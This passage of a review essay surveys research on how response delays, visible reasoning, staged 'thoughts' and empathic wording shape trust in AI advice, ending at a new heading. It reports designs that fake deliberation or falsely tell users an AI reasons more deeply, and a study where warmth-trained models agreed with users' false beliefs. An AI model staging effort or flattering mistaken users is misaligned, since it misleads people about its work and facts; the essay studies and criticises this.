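The labour illusion could also explain the votes on compar:IA. Readers might see more work in text that unfolds than in text that appears at once, which might look prewritten. Easier reading would explain the votes equally well, because readers can follow text that arrives at a comfortable pace but may skim a sudden block of it. A replay changes both the appearance of effort and the ease of reading, so the field data cannot separate the two explanations. Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that could separate them. Readers would see the same answer either unfold at a readable pace or arrive mostly in one burst, and half of them would learn that software sets the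 pace regardless of how much work the model did. If the advantage of unfolding text shrank among those readers, they had been giving credit for effort. If it stayed the same, the text was probably just easier to read.

### How much thought a question deserves

People don't admire someone who agonises over an easy choice. Kupor, Tormala and colleagues showed this in *Thought Calibration* using real waiting times. They had 347 people online look at two microwave ovens and told them that another participant, Mark, was choosing between the same pair. Mark did not exist, and the screen moved on after either 15 or 90 seconds. In the easy version the ovens differed only in their shade of grey, while in the hard version they had different features that were awkward to compare.

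Participants then rated how willing they would be to take Mark's advice in future. When the choice was hard, he scored 4.27 out of 7 if he took 90 seconds and 3.57 if he took 15. When it was easy, he scored 3.91 if he took 90 seconds and 4.38 if he took 15. Kupor and colleagues found the same pattern with a blackjack player. The player gained influence by thinking hard about a hand worth 15, where another card might lose him the game, and lost influence by thinking hard about a hand worth 5, where it couldn't.

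These results resemble those of Critcher and colleagues, whose readers thought less of a man who was slow to hand in a wallet because his slowness suggested mixed motives. Here, slowness suggested poor judgement. On either account, a human adviser would gain by pausing over the bookkeeper and lose by pausing over the wallet, but a program that waits ten seconds before every reply would pause over both.

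People may also think different tasks are hard for machines than for humans. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven experiments with 1,928 people, comparing forecasts from a colleague with forecasts from a statistical program called StatCast. In one experiment, 486 participants judged sales forecasts that had supposedly come quickly or slowly. They rated a colleague's slow forecasts as far more accurate than his quick ones (4.85 against 3.34 out of 7), but StatCast's slow forecasts as slightly less accurate than its quick ones (4.69 against 4.91). Participants believed that slow forecasts had taken more effort for both the colleague and the program. But 81% of those asked about humans called forecasting difficult, while 79% of those asked about algorithms called it easy, and extra effort on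 an easy task did not raise the program's accuracy ratings.

In the last experiment, two hundred people saw a program's predictions for twelve football matches, along with the time each had supposedly taken, either about 1 to 3 seconds or about 11 to 13. They picked three predictions and earned 5 pence for each one that came true. Quick predictions made up 63.5% of their choices. These choices measure reliance, which the chatbot experiment did not.

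Difficulty explains only part of this. In two further experiments, Efendić and colleagues told participants that a forecast was hard because it rested on one or two pieces of information, or easy because it rested on nine or ten. Participants judged slow forecasts more accurate than quick ones when the task was hard. When it was easy, they judged slow forecasts less accurate in one experiment and no different in the other. Yet slowness still helped human forecasters more than it helped the program, so people seem to have another reason to distrust a slow program, possibly a suspicion that it is faulty.

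The participants in these experiments read about delays rather than experiencing them, and a forecasting program does less than a chatbot. But delays can reduce trust in conversation too. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) reports that delays reduced people's trust and their willingness to keep talking, and that most participants would have chosen the fastest system. Even if a pause seems thoughtful at first, it may become tiresome with repeated use. When Efendić and colleagues showed people twelve football predictions that were either all quick or all slow, the slow ones were rated 0.44 points lower in quality at the start and 0.78 points lower by the end.

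Whether a pause raises or lowers trust in moral advice therefore depends on whether users think moral questions are hard for a machine, which none of these experiments measured. A user who expects the assistant to look up the rule on expense fraud may take a ten-second silence for a glitch, while one who thinks it has to weigh a friendship against the donors' money may find the same silence reassuring. Efendić and colleagues warn that moral judgements may follow different rules, citing earlier work in which long deliberation built trust when the choice was tragic but undermined it when the choice should have been unthinkable, as with an indecent proposal.

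### Whether developers should add a pause

Tan and colleagues conclude that developers could adjust delay to suit the task instead of always reducing it, and that writing assistants, for example, might deliberately slow their replies. In *Why Faster AI Isn't Always Better*, an article from NYU Tandon, where Tan works, she says that "a short pause can signal care and deliberation".

The better argument for a pause is that it could give the user time to think. Designers call this *positive friction*, a small, deliberate slowdown that interrupts automatic responses. The woman at the charity might use ten seconds to consider what she would do if her friend denied everything. There is little evidence so far that people use a wait this way. Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay in the chatbot experiment, five, all of whom had waited 9 seconds, described doing something useful with it, such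 as planning their next question or rereading the instructions.

The pause may have come too early, before the user had any advice to weigh. A pause after the advice appears would let her reflect on it before acting. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes making users who trust an AI too much wait ten seconds between seeing its prediction and making their final decision. For users who trust it too little, the paper proposes falsely telling them that the AI is reasoning more deeply. Both measures are meant to help people rely on the AI more appropriately.

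Some would defend even a misleading pause as *benevolent deception*, computer scientists' term for misleading users for their own good. It might help users like the dermatologists who ignored correct advice. But developers have grounds for raising users' trust only when they know the advice is reliable on a certain kind of question, and in that case they can tell users so and show them the record.

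The technology writer Mike Elgan (2026) objects to the idea in *AI researchers want AI to fake “thinking”*. He considers the participants' belief that the chatbot was deliberating a delusion, and thinks researchers who discover a delusion should correct it, not recommend ways to exploit it. He grants that websites have long used fake progress bars, but says nobody believes a progress bar has thoughts or feelings. Many people are coming to believe this of chatbots, he argues, and companies can profit from the resulting attachment.

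Elgan is a little hard on the researchers, since they raise much of this themselves. Tan and colleagues warn that novices may trust slow answers too much, and that users cannot check how long the processing took. They borrow the term *performative deliberation* for timing tricks that lead users to credit a system with reasoning it hasn't done. They want users to know about or control any delay a developer adds to influence how users see the replies. They see less need to explain a delay that comes from real computation, such as the time a model spends writing a chain of thought.

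Elgan would prefer answers to come as fast as possible. Votes on compar:IA suggest that this would also affect how answers come across, because people judged the same words more harshly when they arrived all at once. Developers therefore can't avoid the issue by choosing the fastest speed. In the same study, however, longer waits didn't lead to more votes, and users asked fewer follow-up questions after them, which gives developers a practical reason not to add silence.

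A delay can be judged by whether it would still serve its purpose if users knew the reason for it. An assistant that says "take a minute before you decide" can explain why without weakening the advice. A silence meant to make the assistant look thoughtful would probably stop working once users knew that the answer was already available. Showing a stored answer at reading speed could pass or fail this test, depending on why people prefer text that appears gradually. The slower display helps them if it makes the text easier to follow, but if they prefer it because it looks like work, the developer is staging work that the model did earlier for someone else.

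## Showing the reasoning

Many assistants show their reasoning as text while the user waits. If the woman at the charity had used one of these, she might have read a few lines about her friend's motives, the donors' money and the risk of a false accusation before the advice appeared. The main argument for showing these steps is that a user may notice a wrong one, which she couldn't do by watching pulsing dots for ten seconds. But most of the text gives reasons for the answer, so it may simply persuade her.

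Most experiments have used thoughts that argue for an answer. Some chatbots instead show thoughts that express an aim, such as being supportive, as in *Watching AI Think*.

### The hiring experiment

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested what happens when the reader knows something important that the AI doesn't. They preregistered the experiment, recording their plan in advance, and had 752 people play hiring managers. Each candidate had scores from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. A formula combined the three scores, giving personality fit the most weight, to determine whether hiring the candidate was correct.

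Participants studied ten past decisions to learn what the employer wanted. For each new candidate, they decided alone, saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and decided again. They earned $4 for taking part, plus 7.5 cents for every correct decision, whether made before or after the advice. They got no feedback between rounds.

In the first 20 rounds, both the participants and the AI had only education and experience data. In the last 20, participants also had the personality score, and the researchers told them that the AI still did not. This gave participants good reason to overrule the AI more often.

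One group saw only a spinner labelled "AI is thinking" before each recommendation. The second read one paragraph of reasoning, and the third read three. The spinner ran for as long as the single paragraph took to appear, so the wait can't explain a difference between the first two groups.

| Reasoning shown | Agreed with the AI, without personality scores | Agreed with the AI, with personality scores | Accuracy gained from personality scores |
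|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| One paragraph | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Three paragraphs | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

People who read its reasoning agreed with the AI more often, and the difference was larger when they knew something the AI didn't. They also gained less from that extra knowledge. Three paragraphs of reasoning raised agreement about as much as one.

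The "trust" in the paper's title is agreement with the AI in the final decision. This measures reliance, and it includes candidates on whom the participant had agreed with the AI from the start. The effect was also small, at four percentage points. Krügel and colleagues detected no effect from adding an argument to moral advice, but they could easily have missed one this small.

Readers of the reasoning gained less in accuracy partly because they did slightly better in the first 20 rounds, when following the AI was usually wise, and so had less room to improve. The rest of the shortfall of two or three points reflects knowledge that people had but didn't use.

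### What the participants read

Chen, Gao and Liang had a good reason to expect the opposite result. They point out that a model's reasoning naturally contains inconsistencies and signs of uncertainty, and that nobody designs it to persuade, so it might help readers see when the model is likely to be wrong. But Gemini's reasoning was too long, so instead of the original, their participants read a shorter version that the researchers had produced with prompts.

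The prompt for the three-paragraph version required three reasons supporting the decision, written in the first person, not in the past tense, and "as if you are figuring things out in the moment". The prompt for the one-paragraph version required a clear decision and ruled out anything like "difficult to decide", but the text also had to begin as though the decision were still open.

So the experiment partly tested performed deliberation. The reasons came at least loosely from Gemini's own reasoning. But Gemini had already made its recommendation, and it gave the impression of still working towards a decision because the prompts required this for every candidate, however obvious or borderline.

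A sample in the paper shows how much this could hide. It is an argument against hiring a candidate with little education (1) and medium experience (3). The first paragraph notes that the employer rejected someone with better education (4) and the same experience. The second mentions in passing that the employer hired someone with that same better education (4) and *less* experience (2). The ten past decisions in the published prompt also include two people with identical scores, one hired and one rejected. Education and experience clearly don't explain these decisions, which strongly suggests that the missing personality score matters. The sample doesn't point out the conflict, and if Gemini's original reasoning did, the rewriting removed it.

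The experiment therefore shows that people follow an AI's recommendation more often after reading a one-sided case for it, presented as live thinking. It doesn't show that a model's unedited reasoning has the same effect. It also can't separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of presenting them as live thinking, because the comparison group saw neither the reasons nor the presentation. That would require another group that read the same reasons as a plain account of a decision already made. If that group followed the AI less often than people who read the reasons as live thinking, the presentation would explain the difference.

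Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) write in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that the result still matters for commercial products, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also show users what seem to be summaries.

### Raw reasoning and tidier versions

Palod and colleagues compared unedited reasoning with several alternatives. They recruited people who had finished secondary school and gave them problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which most could follow but not solve. Each participant judged whether eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 were correct, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Four of the answers were correct. Each of the five groups had about 25 people.

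| Shown with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| R1's full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of it | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An explanation arguing that the answer was correct | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces made people accept answers whether or not they were correct, but their figures are more favourable to the traces. People who saw the full chain of thought accepted many more correct answers than those who saw no reasoning, and no more wrong ones. People accepted wrong answers most often with the one-sided explanation, which most resembles the text in the hiring experiment, and least often with arguments on both sides. But each percentage rests on about 100 judgements, so a gap of less than about 13 points could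 easily be chance. Only the gains in accepting correct answers from the full trace and the one-sided explanation are larger than that.

Participants also said the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer for 83% of the one-sided explanations and 56.5% of the full traces. Yet a different model had written the explanations afterwards, knowing only the answer R1 had given. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) similarly reports that readers rated R1's raw traces as harder to understand and less faithful than summaries or explanations written later. Even a raw trace may not show what produced the answer, and readers evidently can't tell whether it does from how convincing it feels.

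### Which errors readers catch

Readers are good at catching some errors. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) gave 50 people at a university solutions to problems in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge, some with a single planted error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise. When the reasoning appeared as plain steps, readers found the faulty step 95.5% of the time and reported an error in only 7.7% of correct solutions.

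The layout made a large difference. When the text first set out a plan and then carried it out, readers found 57.1% of the errors and wrongly reported errors in 19.2% of sound solutions. Yet slightly more participants preferred this format overall than preferred plain steps (26% against 22%). Each person judged each format only once in this part of the experiment, so the percentages are imprecise. Participants were also told to look for errors, which few chatbot users set out to do.

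Errors planted in a chatbot's reasoning reduce reliance even when users only have to accept or reject an answer. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, had 68 people ask a chatbot factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The chatbot gave an answer with either sound or faulty reasoning. Participants accepted 94% of answers with sound reasoning and 86% of those with faulty reasoning. Their trust in the information was 4.09 out of 5 when the reasoning was sound and 3.81 when it was faulty.

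Catching an error in the reasoning did not always help readers judge the answer. In the Miami example, both versions correctly concluded that the city wasn't on the West Coast, but the one with faulty reasoning first placed it in California. A reader who noticed that mistake and rejected the answer because of it would have rejected a correct answer. One participant said that when the answer seemed more right than the reasoning, "it made me more wary".

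Sun and colleagues also varied when the reasoning appeared. Some participants saw it with the answer, some saw it after a short delay, and some had to click a button to see it. The timing made no significant difference to trust or acceptance, but with only about 23 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Everyone could see reasoning in some form, so the study can't show whether having it available raises trust.

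Moral reasoning is harder to check than a simple fact such as the location of Miami. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one moral scenario each, a picture with a short text, along with a model's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. They left some of the reasoning intact and damaged the rest by either removing an important premise or step, inserting a contradiction, or adding an invented detail. They then asked participants whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

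Participants reported an error in 69.0% of cases with a contradiction and 66.3% of cases with an invented detail, but in only 39.4% of cases with an omission. They also reported errors in 15.5% of undamaged cases, so even the omission figure probably includes some false alarms. To notice an omission, a reader has to think of something that isn't on the page. Some participants may also have reasonably considered the missing step too obvious to state.

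Omissions were also the most common of the three errors when Park, Deng and colleagues examined the ordinary reasoning of six models. Asking another model to check the text is of limited help. When the researchers specifically asked a model to look for missing premises, it found 90% of the omissions but also wrongly flagged half of the sound texts.

The woman at the charity would probably notice if the visible thinking described her friend's expenses as invented in one line and genuine in the next. She might not notice if it left out whether the director had approved the payments. The hiring experiment suggests that even noticing the omission may not stop her from following the advice. The researchers told participants exactly what the AI's reasoning left out, and people who read the reasoning still followed the AI's advice more than those who didn't.

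### Agreeing with the verdict

After looking for errors, participants in the moral study rated how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements. The two ratings were strongly correlated (r = 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation). People who reported an error tended to trust the system less, but this relationship was weaker (r = −0.45). Park, Deng and colleagues conclude that people trust a model largely because they agree with it, whatever the quality of its reasoning.

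This is plausible, but the correlation is weaker evidence for it than it appears. Asking whether someone would trust a system to make similar judgements is close to asking whether they liked the judgement it just made. The direction of cause is also unclear, because people who agree with a verdict may read less critically, while people who find an error may stop agreeing. The quality of the reasoning did affect trust, which averaged 3.23 out of 7 when the reasoning was intact, 2.86 after an omission, 2.33 after a contradiction and 2.22 after an invented detail. Among people who read damaged reasoning, trust averaged 1.99 for those who reported an error and 3.12, close to the average for intact reasoning, for those who reported none.

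So visible thinking protects people mainly when they examine it, and they may examine it least when they like the answer. If the woman already wants to keep quiet about her friend, she may not notice that an argument for keeping quiet is poor, though she would probably read a poor argument for reporting her friend more closely.

The wording of the thoughts can also discourage scrutiny. Park, Deng and colleagues used confident words such as "definitely" in some texts and hedges such as "might" in others. Participants reported errors in 40.5% of the confident texts and 50.4% of the hedged ones, while their trust ratings hardly differed. Sun and colleagues added a sentence declaring certainty or doubt after both sound and faulty reasoning, so the sentence did not indicate whether an answer was reliable. It still affected participants' trust, and they accepted 96% of answers after a declaration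 of certainty and 84% after one of doubt.

A chatbot's reasoning can also sound tentative without stating any doubt, because a step can be phrased as a belief ("I think the director would be lenient") instead of as knowledge. In three studies with 280 people, Göldi and Rietsche (2024), in *Chatbot Agents Displaying Non-factive Reasoning Enhance Expectation Confirmation*, found that a chatbot met users' expectations better when it displayed its reasoning as belief. Users whose expectations are met may still not trust the chatbot or follow its advice. Göldi and Rietsche recommend such displays partly because they would help a chatbot stand out in a competitive market. A company could get that benefit by phrasing every thought as a belief, even when the model has no uncertainty about it.

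### Judging one's own performance

*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) found no sign that seeing a chatbot's reasoning helps people judge how well they understand a problem. In the study, 559 people worked on ten logic problems of the kind used in American law school admissions, with a chatbot to help. The researchers chose problems so that the models they used got only half of them right. One group saw only the chatbot's answers, another saw answers with a summary of the reasoning, and a third saw the full reasoning trace before they could reveal the answer.

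People who saw summaries trusted the chatbot more than those who saw only answers (3.83 versus 3.61 out of 5), but they solved no more problems (6.11 versus 6.18). Both groups thought they had solved about eight. In all three groups, people's estimates of their own scores were almost unrelated to their actual scores.

The group with full traces did worst, solving 5.46 problems while believing they had solved 7.91, but two other differences might have lowered their scores. GPT-5 doesn't reveal its full reasoning, so this group alone used a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b. It was also the only group that had to press a button to see the answer. The comparison between summaries and bare answers is more reliable because GPT-5 produced both.

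Participants' descriptions of how they worked help explain why showing the reasoning did so little good. About 35% of those who saw full traces, and 27% of those who saw summaries, mostly let the chatbot answer for them. Only 21% of the first group and 29% of the second worked out their own answer first and then compared it with the chatbot's reasoning. People who found the chatbot more interesting and exciting to use overestimated their scores more, and their interest and excitement predicted overestimation better than trust did. Fernandes and colleagues suspect that people mistake the ease of reading a fluent argument for their own grasp of the problem.

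Showing people evidence they can check doesn't always raise their trust. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a display that linked each claim in an AI's answer about academic research to the evidence for it. The 26 participants trusted the AI less with this display than without it, but how much they relied on it did not change significantly.

Fernandes and colleagues recommend that chatbots draw out users' own reasoning before showing them the model's. The hiring experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because participants always made their own decision first and the AI's reasoning still influenced them. But they only had to choose between hiring and rejecting. Writing down their reasons might have made them more likely to notice when the AI's reasoning left out something they knew.

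Another option is to let users change the reasoning. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that breaks a model's reasoning into a branching diagram. Users can edit, add or delete steps, and the program pauses to prompt them for missing information. The 16 people who tried it could quickly find and interrupt mistakes, and they felt more in control and more aware of the model's assumptions than with a simpler version. The evidence is mostly their own impressions, so it doesn't show that they made better decisions. But the design addresses the problem in the hiring experiment, where participants could only accept or reject a recommendation that ignored what they knew. If the woman knew that her friend had already tried to repay the money, she could add that to the reasoning and see whether the advice changed.

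## Expressing empathy

Visible thoughts can also describe how an assistant will treat the user. In *Watching AI Think*, 234 people in the United States each told a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and a situation that had upset them. Before each suggestion, one group saw a panel showing the chatbot's "thinking" for five seconds, a statement about supporting the person's feelings. One statement, written for someone with too many tasks, began "I aim to provide the user with a safe and supportive environment". A second group saw thoughts about expertise, which mentioned evidence-based strategies, for example, and a third saw no thoughts.

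GPT-4o wrote the suggestions, which were short and neutral in tone, and it had the same instructions in all three groups. It advised the person with too many tasks to break them into smaller steps and keep a priority list. No two people got exactly the same text, but on average the advice should have been equally good in every group.

| Thoughts shown | Perceived empathy (0–100) | Understanding and trust (0–100) | Warmth (1–7) | Competence (1–7) |
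|---|---|---|---|---|
| About supporting feelings | 55.6 | 65.4 | 4.71 | 5.29 |
| About expertise | 52.2 | 71.6 | 4.22 | 5.58 |
| None | 45.8 | 61.7 | 4.01 | 5.19 |

People who read supportive thoughts rated the chatbot as warmer and more empathic than people who saw no thoughts, by roughly 0.4 standard deviations. Supportive thoughts did not reliably raise the combined score for understanding and trust, but thoughts about expertise did. That increase may not reflect greater trust, because only one of the score's four statements was "I trusted the chatbot". The other three were about whether the chatbot had understood the person's goals, needs and intentions. Competence ratings and people's wish to use the chatbot again did not differ reliably between the groups.

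The group without thoughts may also have missed the five-second wait, since the paper describes the panel only for the other two groups. A pause alone can make a chatbot seem more thoughtful, and one participant who read supportive thoughts trusted "that it was taking its time to answer me seriously". The two groups that saw thoughts waited equally long, so comparing them isolates the effect of what the thoughts said. In that comparison, the chatbot with supportive thoughts scored significantly higher only on the emotional responsiveness part of the empathy scale (49.1 against 39.2), and that result was barely significant.

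Several participants said the thoughts had affected whether they would follow the advice. One was "willing to accept the suggestion based on the empathy expressed", while another credited the "professional nature" of the chatbot that mentioned expertise. Someone who had seen no thoughts said the advice was good but expected to ignore it, mainly out of boredom. But the researchers had asked how, not whether, the reply influenced people's willingness to follow the suggestion, and they didn't check what anyone did afterwards.

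The answer disappointed some people because the thoughts had raised their expectations. One had expected it to be more empathetic and personal. Others called the supportive thoughts "patronizing" or "inauthentic".

The researchers deliberately staged these displays. Their prompt asked for a statement of the chatbot's values and intentions regardless of what the user had written, and their instructions for the suggestion were the same whether the panel had mentioned expertise, empathy or nothing. One participant said the thoughts "affirmed that its information was based on what it considered reliable sources", although the panel gave no evidence of this.

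### Short inner reactions

Schmidmaier, Rupp and Mayer (2025), in *Using a Secondary Channel to Display the Internal Empathic Resonance*, matched their two groups more closely. They asked 188 people to spend 5 to 10 minutes telling a chatbot about a difficult situation with another person. For every message, the model (GPT-4o-mini) first wrote an inner reaction of up to six words (the prompt's example was "That makes me sad") and then a reply. It did this in both groups, but only one group saw the reactions, in a separate field near the bottom of the screen.

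The median empathy rating was 74.0 out of 100 among people who saw the reactions and 64.5 among those who didn't, a difference of 14.7%. The score for understanding and trust was 10.0% higher among people who saw the reactions (73.8 versus 67.1), but this difference was only just significant (p = 0.046), and the researchers did not correct for multiple tests. They describe the effects as small. People who saw the reactions did not reliably write more or talk longer, and the study did not measure whether anyone acted on the chatbot's replies.

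Because the model wrote each reaction before its reply, the reaction could have influenced the reply, as a chain of thought can. But the prompt asked for a first-person reaction to every message, so "That makes me sad" was not evidence that the model was sad.

Schmidmaier and colleagues recommend telling users that such reactions are a design feature, and wording them to avoid claiming actual emotions. Their own prompt goes against the second recommendation, because its suggested openings include "I feel" and "This makes me". Nobody yet knows how much of the 14.7% would remain if a chatbot followed both recommendations.

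### Warmth and the stakes

*New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao on warmth in a chatbot that gave moral advice. The 447 participants, mostly young, urban and well-educated people in China, began with a six-minute chat about stress. The chatbot expressed care and used emojis with some participants, and was formal, logical and efficient with the rest. Each participant then read a moral dilemma in which either lives or something less serious was at stake. The chatbot gave a prewritten answer, either accepting a smaller harm to prevent a larger one or refusing to cause any harm.

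Participants tended to trust the warm chatbot more when no lives were at stake. When lives were at stake, they thought the formal chatbot was more capable of deliberate moral choice, and even of moral feeling, especially if it recommended the trade-off. Warmth by itself had little effect on either impression. Zhang told Dolan that "a trustworthy AI is not necessarily the warmest AI" and that the style has to fit the situation.

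The experiment can't show which part of the warm style mattered, because the two chatbots differed in formality and efficiency as well as in expressions of care. The warmth also came mostly before the dilemma, in a conversation about something else. The researchers measured trust only by ratings, not by whether people took the advice.

Participants attributed slightly more moral emotion to the chatbot when it accepted harm to one person to save several, whereas most people in the footbridge experiments on human partners thought better of someone who refused. Zhang suspects that participants took the chatbot's answer as concern for the people who would be saved. If so, they may have been looking for signs of care in the recommendation as well as in the tone.

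In the University of Washington thesis *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice*, Su varied only the wording of a chatbot's advice. The 227 participants read advice to a woman about either securing her online account or wearing a mask. Supportive wording strengthened participants' feeling that the chatbot cared, which Su calls affective trust. People with more of this trust were more inclined to follow the advice, but only when the woman faced little risk. Confidence in the chatbot's competence was the best predictor of following its advice overall, and precise wording did little to increase that confidence.

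This fits Zhang and Zhao's result, but neither experiment put participants at risk. Su also did not assign people to different levels of trust, so something else, such as already agreeing with the advice, could explain why those who trusted the chatbot more were more willing to follow its advice.

The bookkeeper's case is hard to classify. Nobody will die, so the woman might respond well to sympathy. But she could lose a friend and perhaps her job, and if people want a more formal adviser whenever a decision feels serious, sympathy might not help much.

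Likeability may also affect whether people see an assistant as a moral guide. Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 758 people for *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*. Respondents who considered language models more likeable also tended to consider them more capable of telling right from wrong, though the survey can't show which impression came first.

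### Training a model to be warm

Researchers can add sympathy to an answer without changing the advice, but developers often make an assistant warmer by training it, which can change the advice too. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) measured this side effect in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 ChatGPT replies from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and the facts. They then trained five existing models on the rewritten replies, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Meta's Llama.

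They tested each model before and after warmth training on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical exam questions. The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. The training raised the error rate by an average of 7.43 percentage points, with increases ranging from 4.9 points for trivia to 8.6 for medical questions. The paper's abstract gives a larger increase of 10 to 30 points, which probably describes particular models under the worst conditions.

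The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions, such as an expression of sadness or a wrong guess at the answer. In the paper's example, a user who feels down about everything asks whether the Earth is flat and adds that they think it is. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one expresses sympathy and then agrees: "You're right, the Earth is flat!"

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors after warmth training |
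|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 points |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| A mistaken belief | 11 points |
| A mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

These estimates come from separate analyses, so small differences between the rows mean little. But warmth training clearly did more damage when the user was sad or mistaken, and someone asking for advice about a painful decision is quite likely to be sad or mistaken.

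Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues had to show that warmth caused the extra errors. Their best control was to train three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a "cold" style, which was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Error rates after cold training ranged from 3 points higher than the original model's to 13 points lower. The cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm ones in 79% of the comparisons. This largely rules out the conversations and the retraining itself as explanations. The two sets of replies may have differed in more than warmth, though, so the control doesn't show what in the warm style caused the errors.

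Warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. So the training had not made the models generally less able or less safe, and a developer who ran only these tests could easily have missed the increase in errors. The warm models wrote shorter answers, which tended to contain more errors, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase in errors from 7.43 points to 6.99. When the researchers instructed three of the original models to be warm, without training them, errors often rose too, though less consistently.

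The rewriting instructions are one possible cause. As printed in an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), they required GPT-4o to preserve every factual detail, but also to offer reassurance and write replies "acknowledging and validating" the user's feelings. A model trained on many such replies might start to validate the beliefs that come with those feelings. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and honesty often conflict in human conversation, and that people who compare answers may reward warmth over correctness. Either pattern could already have been present in the models and become stronger with training.

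All five models date from 2024, and companies may now use more careful methods. Nearly all the test questions also had checkable answers, and the paper mentions only early evidence that warm models agree too readily in personal matters. Still, if the woman at the charity wrote that she was miserable and that the charity would surely never miss the money, a model trained to be warm might be more likely to agree with her.

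In experiments on users, researchers can hold the advice fixed and measure whether sympathy raises trust, but in real products, training a model to be sympathetic may also make its advice worse. If users trust such a model more, they could rely more on worse advice. Ibrahim and colleagues propose training models on examples of people who disagree warmly but honestly, such as skilled therapists. They have not tested whether that would preserve accuracy.

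### The same words from a person or a machine

The case for empathic wording is that feeling heard can be valuable to a distressed person, even if nobody is listening. AI is good at writing replies that make people feel heard. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) describes a study in which medical professionals compared answers from doctors and AI to questions patients had asked online. Without knowing which was which, they preferred the AI's answer in 78.6% of 585 cases and also rated the AI's answers as more empathetic.

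In four studies, Wenger and colleagues let people choose whether to receive a caring reply from a human or an AI, then gave them a reply that really came from that source. Participants in the first three studies imagined themselves in situations such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had just died. Those in the fourth used their own experiences. People chose humans more often, but when they chose the AI, they said its replies were better, seemed to take more effort, and made them feel more heard.

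The human writers in the first study were five undergraduate research assistants, which was not a demanding comparison, but the third study used replies selected for quality, some of them by trained crisis responders. A more serious problem is that participants saw a reply only from the source they picked. They may have picked the AI when they expected it to do well, which would inflate its ratings.

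An earlier experiment avoided this by assigning replies at random. People described a complex situation they were dealing with, received a reply from a human or an AI, and were told, sometimes falsely, which had written it. The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human ones, but people felt less heard by any reply they thought an AI had written. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, these effects cancelled out when the labels were accurate, so people felt equally heard by humans and AI.

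The effect of labelling a message as human or AI-written is well established. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues gave people AI-written replies and varied the stated author. Across nine studies with more than 6,000 participants, people rated the same messages as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they believed a human had written them (Hebrew University, 2025). Even a reply labelled as human lost some of its value if the reader suspected that AI had helped. TechTarget describes a similar experiment in which nearly 2,000 people read messages from a therapist to a client with depression. Those who believed the therapist was a chatbot were much more likely to find the messages judgemental.

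Rubin and colleagues found that the label mattered mainly for replies that emphasised caring about the person and sharing their feelings. This makes sense because a reader can believe that a program understands her situation but doubt that it shares her grief. She could similarly doubt an AI that says "I find this hard".

But these experiments compare a machine with a person, and the woman at the charity already knows she is talking to a machine, so the relevant comparison for her is between a sympathetic assistant and a plain one. The participants who saw "That makes me sad" also knew they were talking to a chatbot and still rated it more empathic. Not everyone reacts this way. *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal* quotes one user of a chatbot for stress who found "the whole mimicking empathy" annoying and another who could tell it was a bot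 but felt it "was trying to be understanding".

Feeling heard is also different from getting better. There is some evidence of benefits beyond feeling heard, though these may have little to do with empathic wording. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* mentions research in which people talked about their feelings for 25 minutes and benefited emotionally and psychologically, whether they believed their partner was a person or an AI. Some of that benefit may have come from putting the feelings into words, which an assistant could encourage with good questions, without claiming to feel anything.

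The assistant could also show that it has understood the woman by saying, "You're afraid of losing her, and you feel responsible to the donors." This is empathic wording that she can check against her own feelings and correct if it is wrong. A model that had confused the details of her story would be more likely to get it wrong, so checking it gives her some evidence of how well the model has followed her. "That makes me sad" gives her nothing to check. Acknowledging her fear also doesn't commit the assistant to agreeing with her. It can say that it understands why she wants to protect her friend and still advise her to report the theft.

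## Expressing doubt and caution

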